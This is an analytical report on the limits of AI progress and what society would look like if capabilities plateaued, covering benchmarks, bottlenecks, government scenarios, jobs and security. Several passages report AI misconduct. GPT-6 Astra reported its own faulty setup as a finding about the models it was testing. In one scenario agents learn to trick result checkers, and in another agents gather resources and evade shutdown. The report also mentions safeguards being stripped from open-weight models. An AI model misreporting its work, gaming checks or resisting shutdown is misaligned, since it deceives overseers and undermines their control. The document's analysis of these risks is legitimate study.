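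The best models still make mistakes that most people would not. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter score measures the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

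If errors were independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only

0.978^16 = 0.70,

or 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that single-try accuracy, managed 92.4%, because it tends to fail the same questions every time. A company can learn to avoid failures that recur in the same place, so for this model the strict score may overstate the practical problem.

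Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning hardly helped with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strict score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbolic tasks, but by only three in vision.

Models fail more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Individual people answered only 90.8% of the final set's original questions correctly, and nobody tested whether one person could get 16 in a row. The weaknesses are also shrinking. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%.

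Open-ended work is a more serious limit on agents. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. But the summary also reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Hong and colleagues describe a typical failure of judgement. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment on other models, set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

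OpenAI's data show a similar unevenness. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

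Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks vastly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam puts the best models' 80% horizon on METR's kind of task at 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 177 times Google's, which implies in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast.

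The gap is real, but an 80% horizon can make it look larger than it is. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and Ord's constant failure rate, its 80% horizon is about 13 hours. If 19% of its assignments also fail regardless of length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential, the 80% horizon drops to 43 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The benchmark figure is also estimated from a general capability index, not measured directly. Even so, a company that wants four successes out of five on real assignments would have to supervise its agents closely.

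Agents are also weak at learning after deployment. A new employee gets better at a job by doing it for months, while an agent normally has only its notes. Notes can record that a customer prefers short replies, but they are a poor way to pass on a skill. Developers make up for some of this by releasing a better model every few months. If progress stopped, there would be no better models to release, and the lack of learning would matter much more.

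### What could still stop progress

Progress has been accelerating inside at least one leading company. METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. This makes the remaining constraints more important, because faster research still needs computers.

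A shortage of electricity is more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency expects them to use about 1,000 by 2030, with delays in grid connections holding back growth. That is still an increase of about 16% a year. Better methods would add to this growth. If the computation needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a company with no new electricity could still get 2.8 times as much from its computers each year. That gain might shrink, though, because researchers need computers to find better methods.

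The agency also expects shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished part. These shortages would act in much the same way, raising prices and reducing how many agents people could afford to run, but the best model would be no less capable. Scarce memory is a particular problem for agents, which need it to keep track of long tasks. A war over Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made, could do more damage. Existing chips would keep working for years, so AI's abilities would probably rise for a while and then level off as the chips wore out.

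A shortage of data could stall some AI abilities while others keep improving. Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet, but reinforcement learning creates new training material wherever a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. The results of other work, such as choosing a research direction, may take months to judge. AI could therefore remain a tool in fields that depend on judgement while working independently in software.

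A collapse in investment would come closest to causing a sudden freeze in progress, at least at companies that depend on investors, because each of the next generation of training runs may cost up to $10 billion. *Beyond the AI Hype*, from the Centre for Future Generations, finds inflated valuations alongside genuine breakthroughs. But the industry now has large revenues as well as investors' money. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year in July 2026, a level superforecasters had not expected even by December. After a crash, companies could afford to keep selling their existing models, and cheaper research would continue, so a freeze might last only until investors returned.

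Governments could deliberately stop AI progress by banning more capable models, though the main proposals so far would only slow it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI ones. The main exception they make is for a substantial, deliberate slowdown in development.

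## What AI would do in society if progress stopped

If AI stopped improving, the systems already in use would keep working, and people would keep finding new uses for them. Their role would depend on how capable they were when progress stopped, who could run them and how much people allowed them to do. In the OECD's scenario of stalled progress, AI could consist of either narrow tools or simple agents. Scenarios from the British government and a European think tank also examine the effects on jobs, companies and security. They suggest that AI would remain a tool only if progress stopped before agents worked well. By December 2026, it would be too late for a stop to have that effect, at least in software.

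### Two British scenarios with the same AI

The Government Office for Science rated six uncertainties about 2030 on a scale of 1 to 5 and combined the ratings into five scenarios. AI progress slows in two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". Both have the lowest rating for capability, and their descriptions of what AI can do are nearly identical.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
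| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

A 5 for access would mean that many companies and countries compete to build the best systems and that anyone can afford them. A 5 for security would mean that AI acts as intended and that misuse is less frequent and less severe.

Even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of mid-2026. In both scenarios, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. It deals with people and services on a user's behalf about as well as a competent assistant. Agents plan work, delegate it and check one another. They still sometimes need a person's help, and skilled people remain better at open-ended work such as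 strategy and negotiation. Both scenarios describe a slowdown that starts after 2028, not a complete stop.

In Slow Burn, many office workers manage several agents through the day, checking on them periodically and rarely handing over a whole job. Legal liability, imperfect reliability and public opposition limit what the agents may do. Populist parties campaign against AI, which deters some organisations from using it, especially in health care, education and criminal justice. The agents carry out routine digital work themselves, so they aren't tool AI in Karnofsky's sense. They are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a tool, since people stay in control.

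Workers in Open Frontier also supervise several agents, but companies often give the agents much more access and autonomy. Open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, so a business can adapt one to its needs at little cost. Technology, finance and professional-services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminal groups use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of their agents, some of which have gathered resources and evaded attempts to shut them down.

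The office chose a combination of ratings and then wrote a story to fit it. It did not calculate that easier access would lead to these results or estimate how likely the story was, and it left out any response from the British government. Still, the pair shows that the same AI could plausibly have a narrow role or a wide one.

Current evidence is mixed. In one experiment that the office cites, 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even where they had rated the AI's advice as better. Such reluctance would make Slow Burn more likely. However, the AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside software. It found that new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets and make trades, while earlier ones mostly let it read and analyse data.

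### A plateau with two endings

The "Plateau" scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* starts from weaker agents. Developers run out of good training text and find synthetic data expensive and ineffective. They train agents with programs that check the results, but each field needs its own checker, and the agents learn to trick it. Specialised agents reconcile accounts and write code, while general ones lose track of long tasks. By late 2026 progress has nearly stopped, and companies focus on making models small enough to run on phones and laptops.

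*Advanced AI*, a paper by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), presents the same story. Both of its endings depend on a final, very large training run in 2027 by a fictional company, FrontierAI.

In "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly better than the old ones. AI shares fall sharply and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. People have time to adapt. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses against other evidence, and scheduling assistants come with fixed rules against double-booking. By 2029 people see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit".

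In "Decentralised mayhem", the training run succeeds, and the agent works reliably for much longer. Four months later another company, OmniAI, releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good. OmniAI makes the model's safeguards hard to remove and withholds the scaffold that turns the model into an agent. Volunteers soon write their own scaffold, and in December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards. Criminals use the altered models to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. The authorities can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

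The second ending is no longer a plateau, since it begins with a breakthrough. Set beside the British scenarios, the two endings show which assumptions matter most:

| Scenario | Can agents do long tasks? | What mainly limits them | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Yes, where a program can check the results | Liability, reliability and public opposition | Agents under close supervision |
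| Open Frontier | Yes, where a program can check the results | Slow organisations and security fears | Agents with wide permissions |
| A bright winter | Rarely | Their own errors | Mostly a tool |
| Decentralised mayhem | Yes, after 2027 | Very little until new laws in 2028 | Agents that anyone can run |

AI ends up as a tool only where agents don't work. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook for decision-makers, makes the same assumption, describing AI in a plateau as "narrow, tool-like assistance" and giving that future a 5% chance over three years. Even in a plateau, it expects companies to hire fewer junior staff and some start-ups to reach $10 million in annual revenue with 20 employees instead of 50, because organisations would still be learning to use existing AI.

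In late 2026, the best agents could complete software tasks about a working week long, whereas in the think tank's plateau scenario agents were struggling with long tasks at that point. A plateau that began now would start much closer to the British scenarios.

### If the best models of December 2026 were the last

If nobody ever trained a model better than today's best, Claude Fable 5.2 would still complete about two in five freelance projects, and software companies would still use agents to write their code. Turning those agents back into advisers would require taking away permissions that people already find useful.

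Developers could also get better results from the same model by improving its scaffold. In fields with good tests, a scaffold that checks each step and retries failures could make agents dependable enough to work alone.

Lower prices would have a similar effect. A client can let an agent attempt a project and pay a professional only if it fails. If an attempt costs a, checking it costs c and the professional charges P, this saves money when the agent's success rate q satisfies

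q > (a + c) / P.

The Remote Labor Index's July budget was $150 an attempt, and its average professional price was $633. If checking the work costs, say, $10, the agent has to succeed at least 25% of the time to be worth trying. If an attempt cost $15, a success rate of 4% would be enough. Clients would then give agents many kinds of work at which they usually fail, provided that failures were easy to recognise and did no harm.

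The price of using AI has been falling, but that might change if progress stopped. Companies could use the chips they bought for training new models to run existing ones, which would make agents cheaper. But if investors had been paying part of the cost, prices could rise once they withdrew.

AI could also be used much more widely without better models. The Government Office for Science estimates from British official data that about a quarter of firms use AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it. If all firms were the same size, that would be at most about 8% of employees. If three quarters of firms used AI and two thirds of their staff did, the share would be 50%, or six times as many people.

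### What happened with electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor compare the spread of AI with the electrification of factories, which shows why it can take decades to learn to use a new technology. In the nineteenth century, a steam engine or water wheel typically turned long iron or steel shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole building (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

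Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. A visitor to a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 saw one motor driving 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts and belts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The largest gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an idea engineers were already discussing in 1904. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work, put them in a lighter, single-storey building and alter one department without stopping the others.

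Around 1900, steam still supplied about 80% of the power for factory machines. Electric motors supplied just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Compounded, those rates give a gain of at most 35% over the first thirty years and at least 63% over the next ten.

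Economic conditions, more than the motors themselves, caused much of the delay. Factories built for shafts and belts still worked, so it didn't pay to replace them. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. The end of mass immigration from Europe then helped raise wages, which gave owners another reason to reorganise, and in the 1920s they had the money to build new plants.

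This isn't a perfect example of a plateau, because power stations kept improving while factories adapted, but it shows that the way a technology is first used may be a poor guide to its eventual role. An insurance company that gives its staff a chatbot as a tool and changes nothing else is like the mill with one motor and 1,200 looms. It could later reorganise and use the same model as an agent that handles ordinary claims from start to finish, with employees dealing only with disputes.

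AI may spread faster than electric motors did, since software doesn't need a new building. In its Slow Burn scenario, the British office assumes that businesses adopt AI at about the pace of electrification, and in Open Frontier, at the pace of the early internet. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect "long and variable lags" before AI raises economic growth, although they believe its abilities are already growing explosively. If they are right, many of the effects of today's models are still to come.

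Forecasts that stop at 2030 could therefore make a plateau look milder than it would be. In the "modest change" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. A plateau might well look like that for the first few years. Electricity would have looked even less important in 1887, four years after the first motors entered factories.

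### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are impossible to cut off and hard to trace. In a November report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party explain that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Buyers of those products may not know where the model came from, and replacing the model can take months.

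The committees examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best American ones. The Republicans who wrote the report want to limit Chinese influence, which shapes how they present the risks, but their point about recall applies equally to American open-weight models.

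A plateau would probably make open-weight models more important. The British office estimates that they match the abilities of closed models about three months later. If the best closed models stopped improving while open ones still could, the gap might close within a year. The committees report federal findings that major Chinese developers had collected the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. A model that never changed would be easier to copy. The gap might remain if the cause of the plateau held back everyone, as a severe chip shortage would, or if developers stopped releasing their weights.

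If the gap did close, limits on agents that depended on a few companies' terms of service would be much less effective. Slow Burn would become harder to maintain, because employers, courts and customers would have to impose its tight limits on autonomy, and they have little influence over a criminal with a downloaded model.

### Jobs

A plateau would not protect people whose work AI can already do, because adoption would continue. In Slow Burn, AI mostly replaces junior and routine work, and some companies only reduce hiring. In Open Frontier, the most exposed industries make large layoffs. Displaced workers in both scenarios often take substantial pay cuts when they change careers, while health and education lose few jobs.

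AI may already be reducing employment among young workers, but the evidence is mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. According to a Head Topics article in November, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

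The Canadian result suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the decline elsewhere. A plateau would help separate the causes. Young people's employment should recover with the economy if a weak economy were responsible, whereas the gap should widen as more companies adopted the same models, even in good years, if the cause were AI.

If employers believed AI had plateaued, some young people could also benefit. An employer who expects next year's AI to do a trainee's job has little reason to spend three years training someone. If AI will never do the senior part of the job, the company will need future senior staff, who must first be trained as juniors. But each company would prefer its rivals to pay for that training, so there might still be too few junior jobs.

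Work would change even for people who kept their jobs. In both British scenarios, office workers spend less time producing documents or code and more time defining problems and checking results. The plateau would give schools and employers more time to teach those skills, which would stay useful for longer if the agents stopped changing.

### Companies and investment

Leading AI companies are valuable partly because investors expect them to build better AI. In both British scenarios, share prices fall sharply in 2028. In Slow Burn, British credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups collapse, but the country avoids a recession and the market has mostly recovered by 2030. In Open Frontier, the fall begins when customers realise that cheaper open-weight models are good enough for most purposes.

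Once competitors could match the best model, a company would have to make money from something else, such as its computers, its customers' data or software that people find hard to leave. In the "Plateau" scenario, large developers sell packages of office software designed to keep customers from switching. Established companies are well placed to do this, so a plateau could weaken the lead of the best model's developer without making the market for AI products more competitive.

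Dependence on a cheap supplier could also become expensive. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A customer could keep running a copy obtained under the old terms. While AI is improving, that copy soon becomes outdated and the customer needs the next version. If progress stopped permanently, the copy would stay as good as anything else available, so the supplier would have less power to raise its price.

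### Security and time for safety research

A plateau might eventually help people who defend computer systems. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that today's best model could find, and each year its owner uses the model to find and repair 90% of those that remain. If new versions of the program added no flaws, ten would be left after one year and one after two. If AI kept improving, each new model might uncover another hundred that earlier models had missed.

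The early years could still be dangerous, because criminals can search for the same flaws and many owners are slow to fix them. In September, an American developer found that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Five months earlier, the American model had been too dangerous for general release. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

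Several South Korean banks and other financial institutions were hacked in late September and early October. The committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source AI tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If large banks are vulnerable to existing models, small companies and town governments probably are too. Those models would be no less dangerous if AI progress stopped. Security differs between the two British scenarios largely because of whether repairs keep up with attacks.

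Safety researchers would have more time to study each model. Developers now replace models within months, so a result about one model may be out of date before anyone has checked it on another. If the same models stayed in use for years, researchers could repeat experiments, trace the causes of failures and find out which safeguards work outside the laboratory.

Safety researchers might not have the money to do their work, since investment cuts hold back safety research in both British scenarios. If a plateau lasted four years and halved the number of researchers, they would do only two years' worth of work at the present rate. A deliberate pause might be better for safety research, since governments or companies could agree to keep paying for it. Some of the results might also be useless later. The British office suggests that AI might need a fundamentally new design before it could progress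 again, and methods for understanding today's networks might not work on that design.

### A breakthrough after a quiet period

The Government Office for Science warns that slower progress could leave institutions "surprised" by a later breakthrough, although they would also have had more time to prepare. In the think tank's second ending, institutions waste that time. Policymakers treat FrontierAI's success as an isolated case, and few people act on OmniAI's warnings until the attacks begin.

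Use of AI would probably have spread during the plateau, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would already have happened, and a breakthrough would take effect faster than earlier ones did. Suppose a company spends five years giving its agents access to customer records, payments and suppliers. It negotiates the contracts, trains the staff and sets limits based on the agents' known mistakes. When a much better model appears, the company can put it into the same scaffold in an afternoon. The new model gets the old one's access, although nobody knows what mistakes it makes or whether the limits will hold.

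Supervision may have weakened in the meantime. The flight-simulator experiments showed that people are worse at noticing an automatic system's failures when its reliability has stayed constant. Employees who had worked with the same agents for years would know their usual errors and might stop looking for others. A government that had seen no important advance for five years might have closed the office that tested new models.

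Planners tend to prepare for whichever future seems likely at the time. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios, it used the three with more capable AI and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier. After several years without progress, a department might make the opposite choice.

The appliedAI Institute treats its plateau, steady and accelerated futures as mutually exclusive, and says in which of them each of its recommendations would be worthwhile. It recommends monitoring AI's abilities in all three, but setting up an early warning system only if progress continues or accelerates. It recommends planning a rapid response to unexpected jumps in ability only if progress accelerates. A government that followed this advice and believed AI had reached a plateau would therefore have no such plan if the plateau ended suddenly.
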